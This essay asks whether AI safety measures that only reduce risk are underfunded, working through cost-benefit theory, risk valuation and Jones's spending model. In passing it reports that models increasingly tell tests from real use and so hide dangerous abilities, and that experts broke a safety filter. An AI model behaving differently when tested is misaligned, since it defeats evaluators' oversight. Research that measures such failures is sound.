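# Do AI safety measures that reduce risk without removing it get funded?

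## What a partial safety measure is and what under-funding would mean

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. The harms range from a chatbot giving a criminal usable instructions to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Companies, governments and charitable funders pay for this work, and almost everything they can buy is a partial measure, meaning an intervention that lowers the probability or severity of a harm but leaves some of the risk in place. People readily pay for other partial measures, such as seat belts and flood walls. With AI, however, the remaining danger may be the death of everyone, so a measure that only reduces it can seem hardly worth the money. Whether that impression holds spending down is a separate question from whether spending is too low, and both questions require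 some terms to be defined.

### Measuring and pricing a reduction

Suppose a measure reduces a risk from 10% to 8%. The 8% is the *residual risk*, which the glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines as the portion of risk remaining after security measures. The absolute reduction is 2 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 2 ÷ 10, or one fifth.

A safety measure can cut risk by more percentage points in one situation but by a larger proportion in another. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among building stronger models, making them safer and serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the starting danger is high, and from 25% to 14% if it is lower. The absolute reduction is larger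 in the more dangerous case (24 points against 11), but the relative reduction is larger in the safer one (44% against 32%). The policy's proportional effect on the underlying hazard is about the same in both. If the monthly hazard of catastrophe adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), and Gan's rounded probabilities imply that H falls by about half each time, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. Gan offers these probabilities as a scenario built on risk judgments, not as estimates, but they show why anyone quoting a reduction should also give the starting risk. The absolute figure is more useful to a funder, because multiplying it by the size of the harm gives the expected harm avoided.

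That multiplication gives an expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, summed over all the outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people and a 90% chance that nothing happens, the expected number of deaths is 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 100. Cost-effectiveness is the risk reduction, or other benefit, per unit of money. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a $50 million programme that lowers a risk by half a percentage point, or 50 basis points, costs $50 million ÷ 50 = $1 million per basis point.

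Deciding whether $1 million per basis point is a good price requires putting a value on the reduction in risk. Economists measure that value by willingness to pay, the most that a person or a society would give up for a stated reduction in risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, there would be one fewer expected death, and together they would pay $100 × 100,000 = $10 million. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. The EPA notes that it is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

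US agencies use different values for a statistical life. The Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the study. The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its guidance on the subject in February, less than two years after issuing it (CPSC, 2026).

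In the EPA's example, each person pays $100 to reduce one risk of dying that year, but still faces whatever remains of that risk and every other risk of death. Regulators have put a dollar value on partial reductions like this for decades, so the idea that a reduction can be worth buying when danger remains is not specific to AI.

### Two invented programmes

Suppose two unrelated disasters threaten a country, and either would kill 100,000 people. The government has $100 million, enough to fund only one of two programmes. Programme A would cut the probability of one disaster from 10% to 9%, while Programme B would cut the probability of the other from 0.5% to zero.

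| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Risk before | 10% | 0.5% |
| Residual risk | 9% | 0% |
| Absolute reduction | 1 percentage point | 0.5 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | one tenth | all of it |
| Expected deaths prevented | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost per expected death prevented | $100,000 | $200,000 |

A prevents twice as much expected harm as B. B may still feel better because the government can announce that one danger is gone, while A's supporters have to explain why leaving a 9% chance of catastrophe counts as an achievement. Psychologists call it zero-risk bias when people prefer removing a small risk completely to a larger total reduction that leaves some risk behind.

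Choosing B is not always a mistake, though. In the table, A is certain to deliver its full percentage point. Suppose instead that A has only a 40% chance of working and does nothing otherwise. Its expected reduction is then 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points, so B is the better buy if its own 0.5 points are certain. The two are equal when A has a 50% chance of working. A funder who has seen confident programmes disappoint could choose B for this reason, and to an outsider the choice would look just like zero-risk bias. At $10 million per statistical life, B's benefits still come to $5 billion, fifty times its cost, and with a bigger budget the government should buy both.

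### What real AI measures leave behind

Most AI safety measures resemble Programme A, except that nobody has a trustworthy figure for the percentage point. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, is the broadest survey of these measures. It finds that evidence on how well risk management practices work in practice remains limited.

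Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities, but it leaves the risk from any that the tests miss. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

Filters on dangerous requests screen what users ask and what the model answers, but attackers may still find a way round them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic found 2.2 times fewer serious weaknesses per attempted attack after they redesigned their filter. They add that "no defenses are perfectly robust". In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, testers found no method that drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions about weapons. However, experts with automated tools, working outside the test programme, broke an intermediate version. Someone stopped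 by one company's filter can also try another company's model, and the research organisation FAR.AI, in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found that the robustness of safeguards varies substantially between providers and between kinds of danger.

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal workings, for instance to catch signs of deception. The reading can still be wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, current methods rest on assumptions and are not reliable.

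Alignment research aims to make models pursue what their developers intend, but it leaves in place the failures that nobody has learned to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) illustrate this limit in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI systems devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures, but public tests already existed for all ten.

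Because each safeguard misses some attacks, developers use several together, a practice called defence in depth. Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If every attack that beats one also beats the other, 10% do. So the value of a partial measure depends partly on which others are already in place, and a funder who judges each one alone can badly overestimate or underestimate their combined value.

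Cunningham and colleagues counted weaknesses per attempt, and Chen and colleagues measured scores on tests of bad behaviour. Using these findings to estimate a reduction in the probability of catastrophe, like Programme A's, requires further assumptions about who would attack, how often, and what would happen if they succeeded.

### Three claims that can come apart

The complaint that partial measures go short of money because people find them futile contains three claims:

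1. People undervalue partial reductions, relative to the expected harm that the reductions prevent.
2. This undervaluing keeps money away from AI safety.
3. A calculation of costs and benefits would recommend more spending than AI safety now gets.

Experiments can test whether people undervalue partial reductions. A researcher offers volunteers a choice like the one between A and B, fixes the probabilities so that doubt about A's effectiveness cannot explain the answers, and counts how many choose B. Surveys can measure perceived futility, the belief that a measure is not worth taking because the danger will remain. Neither method tests the people who make funding decisions. A foundation's grant committee may share the public's intuitions, or it may employ analysts specifically to overrule those intuitions.

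Showing that undervaluing partial measures keeps money away from them is harder. It requires evidence about actual decisions, such as the reasons funders give, or budgets that favor complete fixes over partial ones of equal calculated value. AI safety has almost no complete fixes to compare with partial ones, so other hazards are a better place to look for such budgets. A small budget isn't enough evidence, because low spending can have other causes. In China, for example, the rules on philanthropy make independent safety groups hard to fund even where the money exists, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*.

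Whether a calculation would recommend more spending does not depend on anyone's psychology. People might value partial reductions and still leave the work underfunded because each hopes somebody else will pay. They might also have a strong bias against partial reductions while a few rich donors push spending past the level a calculation supports. Evidence for one claim therefore should not count as evidence for the others, though advocates easily confuse them.

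### Too little compared with what?

Under-investment means spending below a stated benchmark, and without the benchmark the word has no definite content. Three kinds are in common use.

The most ambitious benchmark for under-funding is a cost-benefit optimum, the level of spending at which one more dollar would buy exactly a dollar's worth of risk reduction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life. To avoid a 1% risk of death, a person would pay 1% × $10 million = $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. Jones then scales this figure down according to how much of the risk the spending would actually remove. His model recommends spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $850 per American, in most of the cases he considers, and he concludes that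 "we are very likely underinvesting". The recommendation holds in his central case, which assumes that no amount of money can remove half of the risk, so a large residual risk is not by itself a reason against paying to reduce the rest.

One reason for caution about the number is that the values people place on small risks may not apply to larger ones. The EPA says its rules reduce risks by up to 1 in 1,000 per year. A 1% risk spread over ten years is at the top of that range, and one that arrives all at once is ten times larger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that work of this kind assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals will harm humans. Someone who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept the benchmark.

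Growiec and Prettner (2025) give a much higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is at the bottom of the range that experts give, and they call present under-investment "colossal". However, the 10% is for a future in which the good outcome is certain. Like Programme B, that would mean removing the risk entirely, which no one is offering to do. They also compare the 10% with an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, but a share of publications is not comparable with a share of consumption. The calculation supports the view that removing the risk is worth a great deal, but it doesn't directly show how much to pay for removing a tenth of it.

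A simpler benchmark is what society spends on a comparable hazard. Jones uses Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If AI is at least that dangerous, as many experts believe, similar spending might be reasonable. The comparison is useful for checking whether a society treats similar risks consistently, but it doesn't show whether the society spends the right amount. Jones grants that there is little reason to think the 4% was optimal, and the pandemic was short.

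The last benchmark is the amount experts say they want spent on safety. Gan cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Developers have also set targets. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent AI. These figures are easy to check for anyone with access to a company's accounts. But a stated preference doesn't include a calculation of how much spending is needed, and experts who work on safety have a stake in how much funding it gets.

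The benchmarks are also shares of different things. One is a share of national income, and the other is a share of a company's research budget or computing power. A developer could meet the one-third standard in a country that spends far less than 1% of GDP on AI risk, so whether there is "under-investment" depends on which benchmark is used.

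## What theory says a partial reduction is worth

In a simple cost-benefit analysis, a reduction in risk is worth the expected harm it prevents, even if some risk remains. Expected value is linear in probability, so lowering the probability of a disaster by d reduces the expected harm by d × L, where L is the size of the harm, regardless of the starting probability. For a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, a fall from 60% to 59% prevents 1,000 expected deaths, and so does a fall from 1% to zero.

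The linear rule holds only under four conditions. Money has to be worth as much to the payer if the disaster happens as if it doesn't. The measure has to lower the risk by its percentage point whatever other measures are in place. The harm has to be the same size whatever other dangers people face, now or later. And the payer has to care about how the world turns out, rather than about having personally changed it. If any of these conditions fails, a partial reduction can be worth more or less than the rule implies, and occasionally almost nothing.

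### Paying to remove bullets

A puzzle about Russian roulette covers the case where money loses its value if the disaster happens. The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011) traces it to the economist Richard Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A player forced to use a six-chamber revolver can first pay to have one bullet removed. Removing one of four bullets raises the chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6, and removing the only bullet raises it from 5/6 to 6/6. The gain is 1/6 in both cases, but most people feel that removing the only bullet is worth more.

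Suppose that money is worthless to the dead and that the player has $300,000. Write u(w) for the value of being alive with wealth w, and count death as zero. The most the player should pay, m, is the sum that makes paying and not paying equally good in expectation:

- Four bullets: 3/6 × u(300,000 − m) = 2/6 × u(300,000), so u(300,000 − m) is two thirds of u(300,000).
- One bullet: 6/6 × u(300,000 − m) = 5/6 × u(300,000), so u(300,000 − m) is five sixths of u(300,000).

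The player facing four bullets should accept a bigger drop in the value of life after the game, and so should pay more. If u is proportional to wealth, the payments are $100,000 and $50,000. The Big Questions compares removing one of four bullets with removing both of two. The first raises the chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6, and the second raises it from 4/6 to 6/6. In both cases the old chance is two thirds of the new one, so both removals are worth $100,000, even though the second reduces the risk of death by twice as much.

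A Russian roulette player with four bullets in the gun will pay more to reduce the risk because they will probably die anyway, so any money they keep has only a 2/6 chance of being useful to them. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the dead-anyway effect. If money is worthless to the dead, willingness to pay for a very small reduction is proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the risk of death. Someone at a 50% risk should therefore pay twice as much for a tiny reduction as someone at almost no risk. At a 10% risk they should pay only about 11% more, and at the risks most safety regulations address, the difference is too small to notice.

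Bequests weaken the effect and can reverse it. Suppose a dollar left to heirs is worth k times a dollar in the player's own hands, and the value of money is proportional to the amount. The four-bullet payment is then 2/(1 + k) times the one-bullet payment. It is double when k is zero, a third larger when k is one half, and equal when k is 1. If k is 1.5, the player should pay more to remove the only bullet, which matches intuition. Pratt and Zeckhauser think people usually value money more while alive than as a bequest. They grant that a parent whose family would lose an income may value money left to the family more, and that buying life insurance can be a sign of this.

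In *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), the economists Friedrich Breyer and Stefan Felder point out that the explanation depends on the absence of markets for annuities and life insurance. Pratt and Zeckhauser similarly prove that if people with identical prospects could buy complete and fairly priced insurance in advance, their total willingness to pay for a given reduction would not depend on who bore the risk.

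Even without such markets, a person buying a large risk reduction gets poorer, and each further dollar becomes harder to give up. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment effect. They suggest that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to eliminate one tenth of an expected death, but a typical individual facing that whole one-tenth risk would probably not pay that much. In their worked example, the dead-anyway effect is stronger when the measure removes a tenth of the risk, and the high-payment effect is stronger when it removes a quarter.

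Pratt and Zeckhauser don't think governments should value risk reductions as the roulette player does. A dying patient may rationally spend nearly everything on a slim chance of a cure, but a health service spends money raised from everyone, and most of those people will survive and have other uses for it. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore ask what identical people would agree to before any of them learned who would face which risk. Given equal wealth, they would want the last dollar spent at each level of risk to buy the same reduction, which restores the linear rule for a public funder.

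That argument fits extinction risk poorly, because extinction would kill the taxpayers as well. Pratt and Zeckhauser's formula for public spending includes the average probability of death across the population, and when a single event would kill everyone, that average is at least the probability of the event. If extinction happens, money saved by skipping a safety measure is useless, and no heirs remain to receive it. By the 1/(1 − p) rule, a 10% chance of extinction makes a small reduction worth about 11% more to the people at risk, and a 50% chance makes it worth twice as much. On this account, a large residual risk is a reason to pay somewhat more for a given reduction.

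### Layers that fail together

Unlike the roulette player, the buyer of a safeguard often doesn't know exactly how much risk the payment removes, because when safeguards are layered (defence in depth), the result depends on whether they fail together. If three layers each stop 70% of failures, 2.7% of failures get through when the layers are independent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and 30% get through when they are fully correlated.

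Each of the three independent layers stops 70% of the failures that reach it, so a funder could reverse their order without changing the result. The first layer cuts the share of failures getting through from 100% to 30%, a gain of 70 percentage points. The second cuts it to 9%, a gain of 21 points, and the third to 2.7%, a gain of 6.3. The last layer adds less only because the others have already removed most of the danger, but 6.3 points is still the right figure to compare with its cost.

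Real layers probably fall between the extremes. Suppose one failure in ten gets past every layer, perhaps because all the layers rely on the same mistaken assumption, and the layers are independent for the rest. Each layer stops 70% of failures when tested alone, but about 11% get past all three, four times as many as under full independence. Adding more layers of the same sort could not bring that share below 10%.

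A weak safeguard can be a better purchase than a strong one if it fails independently of the layers already in place. If those layers let 30% of failures through, another that misses all the same cases adds nothing, however good its own test results. A layer that independently stops only 40% of failures lowers the figure to 18%.

### When a small step really is futile

Effort doesn't always raise the chance of success at a steady rate, so the feeling that a small step is pointless can be correct. Many projects have little chance of success until much of the work is done, after which the chance rises quickly and then levels off. A common model of this S-shaped curve uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. Each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and adding 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.105.

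| Chance of success before | Chance after a step of 0.1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.94% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 52.50% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 90.86% | 0.86 |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 |

The gain from the same step is about 24 times as large at 50% as at 1%. If a funder thinks a project has a 1% chance of success and they have other uses for the money, they may be right to spend it elsewhere. But the gain is just as small at 99%, so the curve doesn't provide a general reason to spend money on removing the last traces of a risk.

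Low on the curve, each step also makes the next one more valuable. Moving from 1% to 50% takes 46 steps of 0.1, which add just over 1 percentage point each on average, ten times the gain from the first step. A funder who considers the steps one at a time could reject the first and never reach the others, even if all 46 together would be well worth funding. The value of a small donor's contribution therefore depends heavily on whether anyone else will pay for the rest.

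In the extreme case there is a hard threshold, and any effort that falls short of it achieves nothing, just as a dam across nine tenths of a valley holds back no water. Some critics of piecemeal AI safety work argue this way. They are right that a partial step has no value if the threshold is known to lie beyond any affordable budget.

But funders rarely know the threshold. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between $1 billion and $11 billion. Each additional $100 million within that range then raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The project still succeeds only if funding reaches the actual threshold, but the funder's expected success rate rises in a straight line. If the funder thinks the threshold is more likely to be near the middle of the range, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, steepest where the threshold probably lies.

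Uncertainty about where a project stands on an S-curve has a similar effect. A funder might be 90% sure that a project's chance of success is 1% and think there is a 10% probability that it is 50%. A step that adds 0.10 percentage points in the first case adds 2.50 in the second, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 2.50 = 0.34 points. This is more than three times the gain if the chance were known to be 1%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the less likely case.

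Uncertainty helps only if there is some chance that the budget is large enough to make a difference, and a funder with good evidence that it isn't should stop. The smoothing also changes only the average result, so the $100 million still has a 99% chance of making no difference.

### Other catastrophes

The value of removing a percentage point of risk also depends on dangers that the measure doesn't affect. Suppose an independent disaster has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Removing 1 point from the first risk then adds only 0.8 points to the chance of survival, because the other disaster might kill everyone anyway. With two independent dangers at 50% each, the chance of surviving both is 25%. Eliminating one raises it to 50%, and eliminating the other as well raises it to 100%, so the second removal gains twice as much as the first. People who object that "something else will kill us"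 are therefore right that other dangers make reducing this one less valuable.

Disasters that leave survivors poorer can have the opposite effect. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider two disasters that will each halve consumption at a known date unless society prevents them. If only one threatened, society would give up at most 33% of its consumption, both today and at that date, to prevent it. If the other disaster will strike anyway, the figure rises to 40%, because losing half of their consumption hurts people more when they are already poor. The figure rises only if people are fairly averse to such losses (a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1).

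The same aversion limits how many disasters society should try to prevent. In the example, preventing either disaster alone is worth 40% of consumption, but preventing both is worth only 60%. Suppose each costs 35% to prevent. Considered alone, each passes a cost-benefit test. But once society has paid to prevent one, it would give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% cost, so the best policy is to prevent exactly one.

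Small projects that are each worth funding alone may not all be worth funding together. If society faces a long list of minor catastrophes, each worth 2% of consumption to avert and each costing 1.5%, Martin and Pindyck calculate that it should avert only 17 of them, or 6 if people are much more averse to losses. These effects would matter for a set of programmes that together took a large share of national income, but not for a grant of a few million dollars, which is too small to change the economy.

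Martin and Pindyck also find that a society would pay more than half as much to halve the likelihood of a catastrophe as to eliminate it. With the degree of aversion in the two-disaster example, a society that would give up 40% of its consumption to eliminate a recurring catastrophe would give up 25% to halve its likelihood. The welfare benefit of halving is exactly half that of elimination, as the linear rule requires. The payment is more than half because a society that has already given up a quarter of its consumption finds it more painful to give up more.

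Martin and Pindyck's formula gives a rough value for a partial reduction in risk, which Growiec and Prettner's estimate left open. If eliminating a risk is worth 10% of consumption, removing a tenth of it is worth about 1.1%, assuming the same risk aversion as in the example. The value is rough because the formula is for catastrophes that shrink the economy and can recur, while extinction happens once.

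How much of each risk to remove then depends on how the cost rises as more of it is removed. Martin and Pindyck find that if removing each equal slice of a risk takes the same proportion of income, society should eliminate some risks, ignore others, and partly reduce at most one. If the first slice costs almost nothing and the last is prohibitively expensive, society should partly reduce every risk. Jones assumes that no amount of money can remove half of the AI risk, which is closer to the second case.

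### Later centuries

Future dangers matter as well as present ones, especially to people who want to prevent extinction because they value all the generations that would follow. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is very high should therefore value reducing it less.

In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has value afterwards. Someone then cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, with no effect on later risk. The calculation has three parts:

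1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. If humanity survives it, the present century and the expected later ones are together worth v/r. At a risk of 20% per century that is 5v.
3. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving the risk for a century gains half the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it completely for a century gains only the value of one century, because the risk returns to its full level in the next.

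Taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth less when r is high. Taking 1 point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, while taking 1 point off a 2% risk is worth half a century. This is consistent with the linear rule because r stands for all later risk as well as this century's, so survivors can expect to last longer in the 2% case. With later risk held fixed, every point off this century's risk is worth the same.

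*High risk, low reward* values a permanent cut differently, at f/(1 − f) × v/r, where f is the fraction of risk removed in every century, r is the risk per century and v is the value of a century. At a risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of the risk is worth five ninths of a century, removing 90% is worth 45 centuries, and removing 99% is worth 495. Each further reduction of the same size is worth more than the one before, and total elimination has infinite value, so a strong preference for eliminating the risk entirely would be correct. Thorstad knows of no proposed measure that could do this.

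One objection is that risk may fall later. If humanity is in a "time of perils", surviving it opens up a long and safe future. Thorstad's model allows for this. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. The same cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, and about a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty.

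Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. He argues that if new technology made this century dangerous, later technology could make later centuries worse, and that hopes of humanity becoming wiser are short on detail. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large omission for AI safety, since some people who want to reduce AI risk expect that kind of change.

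*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk might be much lower than 0.1% per year. The possibility of a safe future can also affect the expected value even if that future is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk drops to 0.1% per century after two centuries and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century. The expected value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely future.

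Thorstad's argument is best read as limiting claims that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable, not as showing that the work is futile. Even in his least favourable model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of everything good that happens to humanity in a hundred years. But he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more than cutting the risk by one trillionth.

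### Wanting to have made the difference

So far we have assumed that the payer cares only about outcomes. Many donors also want to know that their own money did some good, which is hard to know when it only partly reduces a catastrophic risk.

The hypothetical Programme A cuts the probability of a disaster from 10% to 9%. It changes the outcome in one case out of 100, because in 90 the disaster would not have happened anyway and in 9 it happens despite the programme. Even in that one case, nobody can tell that the programme prevented it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves makes the same point about extinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. Humanity either dies out early or doesn't, and the chance that one person's contribution changes which happens is minuscule, so someone who wants to be sure of making a difference would do better to work on something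 else.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe difference-making risk aversion. A donor with this attitude would rather do a given amount of good for certain than take a gamble that does the same amount on average. In a simple model, the value of an outcome is the square root of the number of lives saved. A programme with a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives then has a value of 0.01 × √100,000 = 3.16. Saving 10 lives for certain has the same value, √10 = 3.16. The donor would therefore choose a clinic sure to save 11 people over this programme, which saves 1,000 in expectation.

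This dislike of long odds of having helped differs from zero-risk bias, although both count against partial measures. A donor who has it also values the complete removal of a small risk less, because that too is unlikely to change the outcome. Programme B, which eliminates a 0.5% risk of an equally deadly disaster, changes the outcome in only one case in 200. On the square-root scale, it is worth half as much as Programme A, or about the same as 2.5 lives saved for certain.

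It also differs from ordinary caution about the world. A person who dreads terrible outcomes might well pay extra to make a catastrophe less likely, though Greaves and colleagues say that this kind of risk aversion can point either way. The case for the clinic requires the donor to be cautious specifically about the donor's own impact, and they argue that this conflicts with wanting the world to be better. Their main example uses a coin toss, here with numbers filled in:

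| | World if heads | World if tails | Good done if heads | Good done if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Steady option | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gamble | 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

If a donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 or 0, with equal chances. With the steady option, it will be worth 20 or 10. With the gamble, it will be worth 22 or 10, also with equal chances, so the gamble is clearly better for the world. But the steady option is certain to do 10 units of good, while the gamble is equally likely to do 22 units or none. A donor who values the square root of the good done scores the steady option at 3.16 and the gamble at 2.35, and so picks the steady option.

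Groups of such donors can do worse together than necessary. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but causes slight harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both people choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives in total and cause no harm. If each wants to be sure of saving lives personally, both choose the safe project, and they still save four lives in total but cause the harm twice. Many separate AI safety funders could have a similar problem if each avoids projects that will probably fail, even when at least one of those projects is likely to succeed.

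Greaves and colleagues argue that these preferences can't be an expression of pure benevolence, but they don't call them wrong, and they consider whether a wish for a more meaningful life might justify them. Others have tried to repair the attitude. *Better difference-making views* suggests, among other changes, comparing the possible outcomes in order from worst to best instead of matching heads with heads and tails with tails. In the coin example, doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, the steady option gives 10 and 20, and the gamble gives 10 and 22. The gamble now does at least as much good as the steady option at every rank, so the conflict disappears.

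The repair does little for catastrophe prevention. If we rank the hundred cases of Programme A from worst to best, the disaster occurs in the worst ten without the programme and the worst nine with it. Only one case in a hundred differs, so a donor who wants to be sure of having helped will still prefer the clinic.

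## Economic models of how much to spend on AI risk

To turn the theory into a budget, an economist needs figures for the value of a life, the size of the risk and the amount of risk that each dollar removes. Regulators have decades of evidence on the value of a life. The only estimates of the size of AI risk are expert judgements, and there is hardly any evidence on how much risk each dollar removes.

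### Consumption now or a better chance of survival

Jones models AI risk much as he earlier modelled Covid-19. In 2020, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that society would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of people, compared with the roughly 4% that the United States gave up.

In the AI model, one person stands for the whole population and divides an income y between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). If it doesn't, the danger is over. The person chooses x to maximise

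u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the value of consuming c during the dangerous period, V is the value of life after it, and β discounts V because it comes later. V covers only the person's own remaining years, so the basic model assumes people are selfish. The dead-anyway effect does not arise, because the disaster can strike only after people have consumed whatever they don't spend on safety.

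At the best level of spending, one more dollar is worth the same in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the value of consuming the dollar. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this first-order condition to give the share of income, s, that should go to safety:

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of life).

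Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries figures he considers low: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption (roughly $10 million divided by $56,000 a year). Their product is 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

For a fuller answer he needs a curve linking spending to risk, and he assumes this one:

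δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. No amount of spending removes the rest, (1 − φ)δ₀. N people each spend x, and α determines how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. The first dollar reduces risk the most and each later dollar reduces it less, so the model leaves out thresholds and S-shaped curves, which can make a small first step futile.

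| Input | Baseline | Range in Jones's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also changes the inputs one at a time. Halving the value of life reduces the optimal share to 8.3%, and counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. The share stays above 5% in every case he lists.

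### Half of the risk or a fifth of it

If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, recommended spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%. In that case, people would spend 59% of a year's GDP over the decade to lower the risk from 1% to 0.93%.

| Share of the risk that spending can remove | Recommended spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
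| 50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 20.8% | 0.39% |

Recommended spending falls by more than half because each dollar also achieves less. Jones defines effectiveness as a fraction of the removable risk, so when the removable part shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.2, the first dollar removes only two fifths as much risk as before. If less than about 12% of the risk is removable, even the first dollar isn't worth spending, so the recommendation drops to zero.

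The risk that no money can remove does not affect the recommendation. In the equation that Jones solves for spending, φ and δ₀ appear only multiplied together, as the number of percentage points of risk that money could remove. For example, spending could remove 0.5 points from a 1% risk of which half is removable, or from a 2.5% risk of which a fifth is removable. The model therefore recommends spending 15.8% of GDP on either, even though the first risk can never fall below 0.5% and the second can never fall below 2%. Under this model, refusing to spend can make sense when money could remove very little of the risk, but not merely because most of the risk would remain.

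### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The recommended amounts are hard to square with Jones's own value of life. He calculates that people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk in the baseline. He gets this by multiplying that risk, half of 1%, by the value of remaining life, about 120 years of consumption after discounting and ten years of ageing. But spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP. That is more than twice what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, and it eliminates only two thirds of it.

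The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The curve includes the effect of ten years of safety spending, but the first-order condition counts only one year's lost consumption as the cost. It compares that cost with the value of a life, which Jones also measures in years of consumption. Counting the cost of all ten years divides the return on each dollar by ten. The first dollar then buys about 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

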